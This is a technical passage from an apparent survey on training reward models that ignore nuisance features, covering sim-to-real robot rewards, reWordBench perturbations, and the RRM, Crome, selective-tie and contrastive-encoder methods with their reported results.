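Mozifian and colleagues tested their policies on a real robot arm. With randomization and image augmentation alone, the arm reached the target in 5 of 10 trials. With an added objective that encouraged invariance, it reached the target in 8 of 10, and with a second version of that objective, in 7 of 10. Ten trials per method are too few to show that one method is better than another.

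Physics needs different treatment from appearance because it can change the correct reward. A reward for the final state, such as whether a drawer is closed, should be the same for a stiff drawer and a loose one. But many reward models estimate progress or the chance of eventual success, which can depend on physics. For example, a robot may have to push a puck to the edge of a table without letting it fall. Two simulated runs may show the puck moving towards the edge at the same speed, but it stops in time on a rough table and falls off a slippery one. A penalty that forces equal scores for the two runs would wrongly teach the model that friction doesn't affect success. If the camera can't reveal the friction, the model can at best predict the average outcome. Randomizing friction is still useful because it produces a wider range of successes and failures, provided that the simulator computes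 a new label for each run.

Choosing the right variations can matter more than adding many of them. In *Learning to Augment Synthetic Images for Sim2Real Policy Transfer*, Pashevich, Strudel and colleagues (2019) used depth images, which record distance instead of colour. They trained networks to locate a cube in altered simulated images, then measured the error on real ones. A search program tried many sequences of alterations and kept those with the lowest error on real images. Some alterations used the simulator's exact object outlines, for example to erase the table or roughen the edges. Policies trained with the chosen sequence then controlled a real robot arm in 20 trials per task.

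| Alterations | Error in simulation | Error on real images | Cube picked up | Cubes stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 cm | 6.5 cm | 3 | 1 |
| Eight chosen at random | 6.6 cm | 5.8 cm | – | – |
| Four chosen by hand | 1.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 9 | 2 |
| Eight found by search | 1.3 cm | 1.1 cm | 19 | 18 |

Eight random alterations made the network about ten times worse in simulation and barely better in reality. The search worked much better, but it needed real images with measured cube positions. A developer with real images labeled with the correct reward could run the same kind of search for a reward model.

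Tobin and colleagues also found that leaving clutter out of the training scenes raised the error on cluttered real images from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Keeping the simulated camera fixed raised the error for isolated objects from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, but leaving out random pixel noise made almost no difference.

### Too narrow and too wide

If the real setting falls outside the randomized range, the training loss does not constrain the reward there, so choosing the range requires some rough knowledge of that setting. Tobin and colleagues, for instance, placed the simulated camera by hand to match the real one, then varied its position by a few centimetres.

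For a model that labels attempts as successes or failures, a classical bound describes the risk. He and Xu give it in this form, with $\varepsilon^*$ in place of their symbol for the last term:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d+\varepsilon^*.$$

The classifier $h$ has error $\varepsilon_S$ in simulation and $\varepsilon_T$ in reality. The distance $d$ is large if two classifiers of the same type can agree on simulated images but disagree on real ones. The last term is the smallest total error across both settings that any single classifier of this type could achieve. Without real labels, a developer can't check that this term is small. The bound also assumes a fixed collection of real images, but a policy trained on the reward changes which images occur. He and Xu therefore treat the bound as a way to diagnose problems, not as a guarantee for a robot acting on its own predictions.

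Widening the range of randomization can make a reward model less reliable on real images, even when the range includes scenes like them. Suppose one in ten rendered scenes looks like the room where the robot will work, and the reward model misjudges 2% of all rendered scenes. If all its mistakes fall in that tenth, it misjudges 20% of what the robot sees. If a wider range makes only one scene in fifty look like the room, a model with the same 2% error rate could be wrong there every time. A penalty on paired renderings reduces this risk because it ties the reward in scenes that look like the room to the reward for the same states in other scenes.

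For policies, He and Xu describe the drawback of randomization as conservatism, meaning that behaviour tolerable under every variation may be worse than necessary under real conditions. The alternative is to make the simulator more accurate. SplatSim, a recent system, rebuilds the appearance of real scenes from recordings. Policies trained in these reconstructions succeeded in 86% of real attempts, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data. However, a more accurate simulator also exposes the policy to less variation, so a new lamp could again make it perform worse.

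### Using a frozen reward in a new setting

These experiments measured policies or object detectors, and far fewer have tested whether a learned reward still works after the move. Wang, Fang and Hager (2024) ran the clearest test in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*. They trained a policy and a reward model together in one simulated setting, where the true reward was available. They then froze the reward model and let the policy continue to learn in a setting that looked different, using only the predicted rewards. The physics and the task stayed the same.

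The idea depends on an asymmetry between the two models. A policy's errors accumulate, since one wrong movement leads to an unfamiliar state and then to further wrong movements. Some errors in a reward do no harm at all. On a walking task with distracting video backgrounds, the predicted rewards were noisier and more compressed than the true ones, but they still followed a roughly straight line, $\hat r=kR+b$ with $k>0$. Such a change leaves the best policy as it was. (This requires episodes of fixed length. If the robot can end an episode early, a positive $b$ rewards it for dragging on.)

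A simple bound makes the asymmetry more precise. If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in every state, any policy's return under the learned reward is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of its true return. The policy that is best under the learned reward therefore has a true return at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.05, the loss is at most 10 out of a possible 100. This bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas Slaoui and colleagues' bound for policies grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The weak point is the assumption that the error is small in every state, because training steers the policy towards states where the learned reward is too high.

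Wang, Fang and Hager tested six simulated tasks. The starting policies had trained on images blended with random photographs, which is augmentation of finished images and not randomized rendering. These are the average scores against the hardest video backgrounds, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Task | Before | After training on predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 303 | 860 |
| Swing up a pole | 376 | 510 |
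| Spin an object | 151 | 193 |
| Stand | 849 | 904 |
| Walk | 377 | 560 |
| Run | 171 | 154 |

On the walking task, a competing method that adapts the policy without any reward scored 541, so most of that gain doesn't depend on the reward model. On pole balancing, the same method scored only 254. The running policy got worse, which the researchers attribute to errors in the predicted reward.

A second set of tests, which varied the background, colours and camera together at intensities from 0.1 to 0.5, gives some indication of how accurate a reward must be, but does not establish it. Training on predicted rewards helped most at 0.4, where it raised the average score by about 70%. At 0.5, the reward model was less accurate and the improvement was smaller. There is still no way to tell in advance when the error has become too large. On a real robot arm that had to reach a red disc, success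 rose from about 50% to about 70% over 25 episodes, a difference of only a few attempts.

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to harder real tasks, including inserting a peg and screwing on a table leg. In simulation, they trained an image encoder, a reward model and a value model, which estimates future reward, on randomized renderings of good and bad attempts. On the real robot, they froze all three and updated only a model that predicts the results of actions. A planner chose the actions with the best predicted rewards. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the robots typically scored about twice as high as with any competing method. When the researchers also updated the encoder, performance collapsed because the frozen reward model no longer received the features it had been trained on.

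In their simulated comparisons, training only on expert behaviour cut success at peg insertion from 90% to 10%, so varying the appearance of images can't replace varying the outcomes they show. Requiring the encoder to reproduce its input image cut success to 32%, probably because it then had to store the random textures that the reward should ignore.

Levy and colleagues argue that a transferred reward only needs to rank real states correctly. This is enough if the robot always moves to the best state within reach, but a planner that adds up rewards can still choose the wrong path. Suppose three states have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the learned reward gives them 0, 2 and 3. The ranking is the same, but a path through two states with a true reward of 1 each now scores 4, while a path through the states with true rewards of 0 and 3 scores 3. The planner picks the first path, although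 its true total is 2 and the other's is 3.

Simulation can also help when its physics are wrong. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, trained a value function $V$ in simulation and added $\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ to the real reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. A real robot learned to hammer a nail and push a puck with 100% success within an hour. Their theorem requires $V$ to be "improvable", meaning that in every state some real action satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\gamma V(s')]-V(s)\ge -r(s)$. If $V$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best real value function, and the robot plans a small number of steps $H$ ahead using a perfect model of the real dynamics, the loss is of order $\gamma^H\varepsilon$. An earlier bound without the improvability condition gives $\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^H)$, which is 100 times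 larger for $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=1$. But the robot received measured object positions instead of images, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward ignores appearance.

Success detectors have transferred less well. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on simulated recordings to judge whether a robot had followed its instruction. With one camera view, it was right for 91% of new simulated recordings but only 56% of real ones, where guessing gives 50%. It recognized only 29% of the real successes. The detector combines the model's own answer with those of small classifiers attached to several of its internal layers. Training only these classifiers on real recordings raised accuracy to 71%, while training them on both real and simulated recordings raised it to 66%. A general-purpose model without this training reached 69%. The simulated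 recordings came from a benchmark with a fixed set of objects, so this experiment tested transfer without deliberate randomization. Neither this experiment nor those of Wang, Fang and Hager or Levy and colleagues compared the same reward model with and without randomized rendering, so they don't measure how much randomization helps rewards.

Randomizing appearance also doesn't remove cues that are too precise to exist outside a simulator. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated attempts that a robot had wrongly marked as successes. A detector that used only the robot's joint readings could identify many of them, but it relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensors would miss. Adding realistic noise to the simulated joint readings would remove this cue, whether or not the lighting is randomized.

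## Rewriting answers to train language reward models

To get two answers that differ only in style, developers usually have another language model rewrite one of them, since a written answer can't be rendered again with a different appearance as a simulated scene can. They are then less sure of the new answer's correct label than they would be of a recoloured photograph's.

### What harmless changes do to accuracy

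RewardBench is a standard test for language reward models. It measures ranking accuracy on 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The items fall into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (conversations where the two answers differ subtly), Safety (declining when appropriate) and Reasoning (code and arithmetic). The best models score 95% or more.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 changes to these items that should not affect which answer is better. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, and Cyrillic letters that look the same as Latin ones. The rest target code, arithmetic or safety. The test compares rankings instead of raw scores because a reward model could reasonably give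 a lower score to an answer full of stray quotation marks, but it should still rank the better answer higher when both answers have them.

The test covered ten leading models. Seven score each answer, and three are language models that compare both answers and pick the better one. The table shows the accuracy of one model of each kind before and after some of the changes. The accuracy before each change varies because some changes apply only to certain items.

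| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Arithmetic answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
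| The other program appended | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

The result for answer formats shows a flaw in RewardBench itself. In its arithmetic items, the final number is always in a box in the correct solution and under an "Answer" heading in the wrong one. A model can therefore score well by preferring boxes, which seems to account for part of the 95%.

With the misleading comments, the smaller model's accuracy was below 50%, worse than guessing, because it usually preferred the faulty program that the comments called good. When the same comment followed every line of both programs, the model's accuracy didn't change. Similarly, the drawer reward ranked every pair correctly as long as the light was the same within each pair.

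The appended program never runs, because each original program ends with a return statement. Both answers then contain the same two programs in opposite order. The smaller model preferred the wrong order 85% of the time, perhaps because it gave more weight to the code at the end.

Some of these changes are debatable, since a user might well object to working code with "bad" written after every line. Paraphrases and lookalike letters are better evidence that the models are unreliable in everyday use, and they also lowered both models' accuracy. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

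Newer reward models still have this problem. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a known weakness, and found severe failures on certain kinds of pair.

### Training paraphrases to similar scores

Wu and colleagues tried to fix this with the consistency penalty already described for images. Their training data consist of answers with recorded scores, and Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose language model, paraphrased each answer. With $s$ for the recorded score and $\tilde y$ for the paraphrase of $y$, the loss is

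$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2+\lambda\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big].$$

They set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 10. For comparison, they trained another model with each paraphrase as an extra example that kept the original's score. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original and changed items.

| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
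| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty gave the smallest drop in accuracy in every category, but part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items. In Chat Hard, the drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points because accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the changed items and fell by 4.2 on the original ones. In Safety, the penalized model was less accurate on both, possibly because the training data contained no safety examples. Wu and colleagues consider the changed items a better guide to quality, since models may have overfitted to the original ones. That argument is weaker for the models in this table, because Wu and colleagues trained them themselves, using conversations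 from a different dataset.

The penalty also helped against changes not used in training. Averaged over all changes except paraphrases, the drop fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points in Chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 in Reasoning. Oddly, the penalty did little for paraphrases in two categories, where the drop went from 6.6 to 6.4 points in Chat Hard and from 4.9 to 5.5 in Reasoning.

The more robust reward model was also more useful for choosing answers. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and selected the one each reward model scored highest. They also fine-tuned a language model on the selected answers. A language model acting as judge rated the penalized reward model's results better in up to 59% of comparisons. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length. On two sets of prompts, the penalized model won 58% and 57%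 of these comparisons when selecting from 64 answers, and 52% after fine-tuning. Each test had only 100 to 250 pairs, too few to distinguish 52% from a draw.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

A developer can also get new training pairs without rewriting any answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", recombines the prompts and answers of an existing preference dataset. The method targets any feature that an answer has regardless of the prompt, such as its length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, without anyone having to list these features.

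For each prompt, the program takes the two original answers and borrows four more from two randomly chosen other prompts. Six answers make 15 pairs, which get their labels as follows:

- The original pair keeps its recorded preference.
- In the eight pairs with one original and one borrowed answer, the original wins because it is on topic.
- The six pairs of borrowed answers are tie pairs.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the longer answer was preferred in about 60% of pairs. In the added pairs, length does not predict the label, because an original answer is equally likely to be longer or shorter than a borrowed one, and neither answer is preferred in the tie pairs. Over all 15 pairs, the longer answer is therefore preferred only about 50.7% of the time.

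Liu and colleagues argue that training on these pairs removes the influence of such features on the reward, but in principle a model can fit all the added pairs and keep its bias. Suppose a reward gives 10 points to any on-topic answer, adds 0.41 if an on-topic answer is the longer of two, and gives off-topic answers nothing. An on-topic answer beats an off-topic one by at least 10 points, and two off-topic answers tie, as the labels require. Between two on-topic answers, this reward still gives the longer one a 60% chance of being preferred. The method therefore depends on networks not learning a length bonus that applies only to on-topic answers.

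The experiments suggest that networks mostly don't. Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise model, which reads both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better, on about 700,000 preferences. They kept only the added pairs where this model's prediction was off by at least 20 percentage points, then trained a new model on 2.4 million pairs in total. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard improved most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

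The effect on policies was larger. Liu and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from a language model and used each reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Its win rate against GPT-4, corrected for the judge's preference for length, was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM. Answers averaged 2,416 characters with the ordinary reward model and 1,723 with RRM. A competing method that explicitly separates length from quality produced even shorter answers, averaging 1,559 characters, and had a win rate of 48.3%.

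The researchers also added an irrelevant phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. An ordinary reward model learns to favor the phrase because answers containing it always win. RRM's training data also includes borrowed answers, so answers with the phrase often lose to on-topic answers without it. When the researchers later added the phrase to randomly chosen candidate answers, the ordinary model selected those candidates more often than RRM did.

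The tie pairs contributed little to these gains. Without them, the corrected win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, and the score on a second test of conversations rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit seems to come from the pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found that using answers from other prompts in this way was effective.

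The labelling rule assumes that even the worse original answer is acceptable. This fails if the prompt asks for something dangerous and the worse answer complies, because the rule then ranks that answer above any harmless text on another subject. RRM raised accuracy in the Safety category from 78.5% to 83.9% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but lowered it from 77.5% to 74.7% in a later comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, which used different training data.

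### Changing one task feature at a time

Borrowed answers teach a model to recognize relevance, but teach it little about accuracy or clarity. Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, adds pairs for such task features. It first shows a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question and its two recorded answers, and asks which features determine quality. In one example, a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming, the language model named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, in that order of importance.

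The same language model then rewrites the answers, with instructions to change one feature at a time and as little else as possible. It improves a feature of the worse answer, for instance by explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat, and the improved version is labelled as better than the original. It also damages a feature of the better answer, and in that case the original is labelled as better. With five features and two answers, each recorded pair yields about ten new pairs.

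These rewrites often change nuisance features too. A more complete answer is usually longer, so the new pairs could strengthen the preference for length that the method is meant to remove. Crome therefore uses the recorded and rewritten pairs as answers to unrelated questions. A complete explanation of global warming is no better than an incomplete one as a reply to a question about cooking, so the two answers become a tie pair even though one is longer.

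If $\Delta$ stands for the difference between two rewards, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta_{wl})\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_{12})+\log\sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big].$$

The first sum is the Bradley–Terry loss over recorded and rewritten pairs, and Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda=1$. The tie term is smallest when both scores are equal. It is then 0.69 per pair, and it rises to 1.13 if the scores are two points apart. For small gaps it is close to $0.69+\Delta^2/8$, so a tie pair acts much like the consistency penalty. (The formula in the paper appears to have one minus sign too many. Taken literally, it would push tied scores apart, while the text describes pulling them together.)

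Tie pairs can reduce a bias that the labellers really have, but they can't remove it. The model in the first section has learned only that longer answers win 60% of the time, which gives length a bonus of 0.41. Adding one tie pair of unequal lengths for every recorded pair lowers the average target to 55% and the bonus to 0.20. Adding nine lowers them to 51% and 0.04. Ties work better when labellers care only about quality and longer answers happen to be better, because the model can then fit both kinds of pair by using quality and ignoring length.

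This method has the same loophole as RRM. Srivastava and colleagues write that the tie pairs train a model to reward bullet points only if the answer is relevant. A model that did this would still overrate bullet points in every relevant answer.

They also prove a theorem about an idealized version in which features are either present or absent and the reward is a simple polynomial. With $k$ task features, $\ell$ nuisance features and $m$ rewritten pairs, the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to

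$$\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}.$$

The number of nuisance features has little effect. With five task features, going from 100 nuisance features to 10,000 increases the second term by only about 41%. But the theorem assumes that changing a task feature doesn't change any nuisance features. This assumption is false, which is why Crome needs tie pairs on rewritten answers.

### How much Crome improves the reward

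Srivastava and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preferences. After filtering, Crome's training set was about 3.5 times as large as the original, similar in size to RRM's. The figures below are for pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs. Wu and colleagues' changed items were not public, so Srivastava's team rebuilt them from the published description.

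| Accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench average | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome had the lowest accuracy on held-out data from the training source but the highest on all the new data except Chat. As in the drawer example, a developer relying on ordinary validation would have picked a less robust model, in this case RRM.

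The advantage in conversation did not hold consistently when Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with three base models, each as both a pairwise model and a Bradley–Terry model. Crome beat RRM in Safety and Reasoning in all six cases, but scored lower in Chat in five and in Chat Hard in three. The largest loss was 3.3 points, in Chat Hard with the Bradley–Terry version of Gemma-2-9B.

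It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from robustness. Srivastava and colleagues report that accuracy fell by a relative 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench for Crome, and by 21.5% for RRM. (The averages in the table give about 17% for Crome and 22% for RRM.) Crome leads RRM by 8.0 points on the changed items, but it already led by 5.3 on the original ones. Most of the lead therefore reflects a better reward model in general rather than a greater ability to ignore nuisance features.

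GPT-4 compared the answers that the reward models Crome and RRM chose from the same sets of Gemma-2-9B answers. With four candidates per prompt, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. A larger pool is a harder test because it is more likely to contain an answer with a rare feature that the reward model overrates.

When choosing between two candidate answers, each of the three reward models selected a harmful one for about 32% of harmful prompts. With 32 candidates, the figure rose to 42.1% for the ordinary model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome. Refusals of harmless prompts were about equally common under all three, at around 6%.

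Srivastava and colleagues also replaced Gemini with a weaker rewriter, the openly available Gemma-3-27B. Crome then averaged 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. It still beat RRM, but its lead shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. In Chat Hard, it fell behind RRM, scoring 68.8% against RRM's 72.0%. The researchers take these results as a sign that the method's strength doesn't come only from the rewriter's knowledge, though the size of the decline suggests that much of it does.

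### Why a paraphrase is not always a tie

A more obvious way to make a tie pair is to paraphrase an answer and require equal scores, but changing the style can change the content. The question about global warming asked for a table, so a paraphrase in prose would be a worse answer even if it kept every fact. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models making unrequested edits, such as adding formality or removing HTML tags. Wu and colleagues checked some of their paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but had no guarantee that the meaning was the same.

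If paraphrasing introduces an error into an answer, labelling the original and the paraphrase as a tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference. Suppose answers with a certain kind of factual error lose 90% of the time in the recorded preferences, a reward gap of 2.2 points. If paraphrasing introduces the same error into an equal number of tie pairs, the average target drops to 70% and the gap to 0.85. Recolouring a yellow towel and keeping the label causes the same problem.

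Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways to make tied pairs, each combined with the rewrites that change one task feature. Besides unrelated questions and paraphrases, they tried aligned rewrites, in which the language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content but keeps the worse answer's style. The two then count as tied. All the methods did better than training without ties. Unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, 5.4 points above RRM, and aligned rewrites gave the best on reWordBench, 12.5 points above RRM.

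The split probably arises because the two tests measure different abilities. reWordBench measures whether a model judges relevant answers the same way when their wording changes. Aligned rewrites train this directly, because both answers are relevant and differ mainly in style. Ties on unrelated questions never compare two relevant answers, so the model can still favour a certain style in relevant answers. RewardBench measures whether a model detects real differences in quality. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the aligned rewrites do not match the better answer's content perfectly, and each mismatch labelled as a tie makes the model slightly less sensitive to such differences. Moving a pair to an unrelated question carries less of this risk because it requires no further rewriting.

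### Choosing which ties to train on

RRM and Crome add large numbers of pairs, which slows training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask whether a few well-chosen ties would be enough. They study DPO, in which the language model serves as its own reward model. The reward of an answer is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, $\pi_0$ is its probability before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

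Earlier in 2026, the same group described two ways preference data can create a bias. A nuisance feature can predict the winner directly, or it can occur alongside a task feature, so that training attributes part of the task feature's effect to it. A tie pair avoids both problems if the two answers have identical task features and each is equally likely to be marked as the winner.

Not every tie has the same effect. Let $m$ be the current difference in reward between the two answers and $d$ the difference in their nuisance features. In a simplified model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the tie loss is

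$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d.$$

If the model already scores both answers equally, then $m=0$ and the tie gives no gradient. A gap of 2 points gives a gradient nearly eight times as strong as a gap of 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore train on the available ties with the largest gaps. Finding these requires only running the model on each answer. They prove that, in the simplified model and with normally distributed feature differences, no other rule based on the gaps alone reduces the bias more in expectation, as long as the added ties have little total weight.

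They also tested a rule that needs more computation because it estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on nuisance features, including the tie's side effects on other weights. This could help because a tie can occasionally increase the bias, but the two rules performed about equally well, and the one that needs less computation did better on one of the language tasks.

In one of these tasks, Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine which hotel is better. Seven other details, such as building age and lobby size, usually favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. To make a tie, the program copies these seven details from another hotel into the better hotel's profile. In a second task, the safe answer to a prompt is always better. It usually contains more emojis than the other answer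 in training and fewer in the test. The table shows test accuracy after adding 500 ties to 5,000 preferences.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural reward model on artificial data, where 500 selected ties outperformed 1,500 random ones.

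A model could also score well on a test with reversed correlations by learning to prefer old buildings, so the researchers ran a further test in which nuisance features were unrelated to quality. On that test, the neural reward model reached 73.8% accuracy with 500 selected ties and 71.1% with random ones, so selection reduced the bias instead of reversing it. On data like the training set, adding every available tie lowered accuracy only slightly, from 83.7% to 82.8%.

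All of these tasks came with a program that could change the nuisance features without changing anything else. Moya and colleagues don't address how to build reliable ties for ordinary text or how many to use, and selecting ties by the gap in scores could make unreliable ones more harmful. If a paraphrase introduces a factual error, a good reward model will score the two answers far apart, and the rule will rank that pair near the top. The filter in RRM and Crome has a similar weakness, because it keeps a tie only if an ordinary reward model gives one answer at least a 70% chance of winning. Some of those ties expose a bias, while others are mislabeled and the ordinary model is right to prefer one answer, but a developer can't distinguish them by the size of the gap.

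## Contrastive losses that define which observations count as the same

Contrastive losses act one step before the reward model's scores, which tie pairs act on. These losses train the encoder, the part of a network that turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They pull together the embeddings of inputs that the developer has declared the same and push the other embeddings further apart.

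### One positive and two negatives

The best-known version is InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Each training example has an anchor, one positive that should count as the same as the anchor, and $K$ negatives that should count as different. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the loss in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}e^{s(u,v_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

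Here $u$ is the embedding of the anchor, $v_0$ is the embedding of the positive, and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the embeddings of the negatives. The similarity $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it runs from −1 to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the model's probability of picking the positive out of all $K+1$ candidates.

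Suppose the anchor shows a closed drawer in warm light and the positive shows the same closed drawer in cold light. The two negatives show the drawer open, one in warm light and one in cold. Their similarities to the anchor are 0.8 for the positive, 0.6 for the open drawer in warm light and 0.2 for the open drawer in cold light, with $\tau=0.2$. The three exponentials are $e^4\approx54.6$, $e^3\approx20.1$ and $e^1\approx2.7$. The positive's share of their sum is 54.6/77.4, or 71%, and the loss is 0.35. If the encoder were more sensitive to lighting, so that the first two similarities were swapped, the share would be 26% and the loss 1.35.

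A constant encoder makes all three similarities equal and has a loss of $\log 3\approx1.10$. The consistency penalty for images was zero for a constant reward, but here the negatives rule out the constant solution. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) gives this as their purpose. The loss also has the largest gradients on the negatives most similar to the anchor. In the example, the gradient on the open drawer in warm light is about seven times the gradient on the one in cold light.

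The formula doesn't refer to drawers or lamps. If the developer had paired the closed drawer in warm light with an open one in warm light, and used images in cold light as negatives, the same training would have produced an encoder that detects the lighting instead of whether the drawer is open. Training pushes the encoder to ignore a feature only if that feature varies within positive pairs, and to represent a feature only if it helps distinguish positives from negatives.

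### Turning an encoder into a reward

The usual reward is the negative distance between the current image $o$ and an image $g$ of the finished task:

$$r(o)=-\lVert\phi(o)-\phi(g)\rVert,$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. Images with the same embedding get the same reward, so whatever the encoder ignores, the reward ignores too.

If the encoder still responds to lighting, the lighting in the goal photograph becomes part of the goal. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for how far the drawer is open (from 0 to 1) and one for the light (0 for warm, 0.3 for cold). If the goal photograph shows a closed drawer in warm light, a closed drawer in cold light gets a lower reward (−0.3) than a drawer 20% open in warm light (−0.2). Averaging the embeddings of many goal photographs helps. If half of them have warm light and half cold, then in either light a closed drawer gets −0.15 and one 20% open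 gets −0.25.

### The same moment from two cameras

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed each action with two cameras at once. The anchor and the positive are frames from the same moment and different cameras, and the negative comes from another moment of the same recording. Instead of InfoNCE they used a triplet loss, which is zero once

$$\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2+0.2<\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2,$$

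where $f$ is the encoder and $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the anchor, positive and negative. Frames a moment apart look much alike, so the encoder has to pick up small changes, such as the level of liquid in a cup. A version for a single camera takes a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor as the positive.

The dataset had 133 short recordings of people pouring drinks for training and 30 others held out for testing. For each frame of one test video, the encoder picked the most similar frame of another. The alignment error measures how far that frame was from the right point in the action. The second column gives the error when the same kind of matching was used to identify facts such as whether liquid was flowing.

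| Encoder | Alignment error | Error on facts about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary image-recognition features | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| One camera | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Sermanet and colleagues then gave a real robot arm one video of a person pouring and rewarded it at each step for matching the embedding of the corresponding frame. The arm was pouring beads reliably after ten rounds of ten attempts with the two-camera encoder, but it failed with the other encoders.

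The training data included the robot's body, though. About a third of the hour of footage showed robot arms, and the researchers found this important. They also list lighting among the features that the paired views help an encoder to ignore. This is plausible for shadows and exposure, which differ between cameras. But both cameras film the room under the same lamp, so the lamp's colour doesn't differ within a positive pair, and the loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore it.

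### The same progress with different bodies

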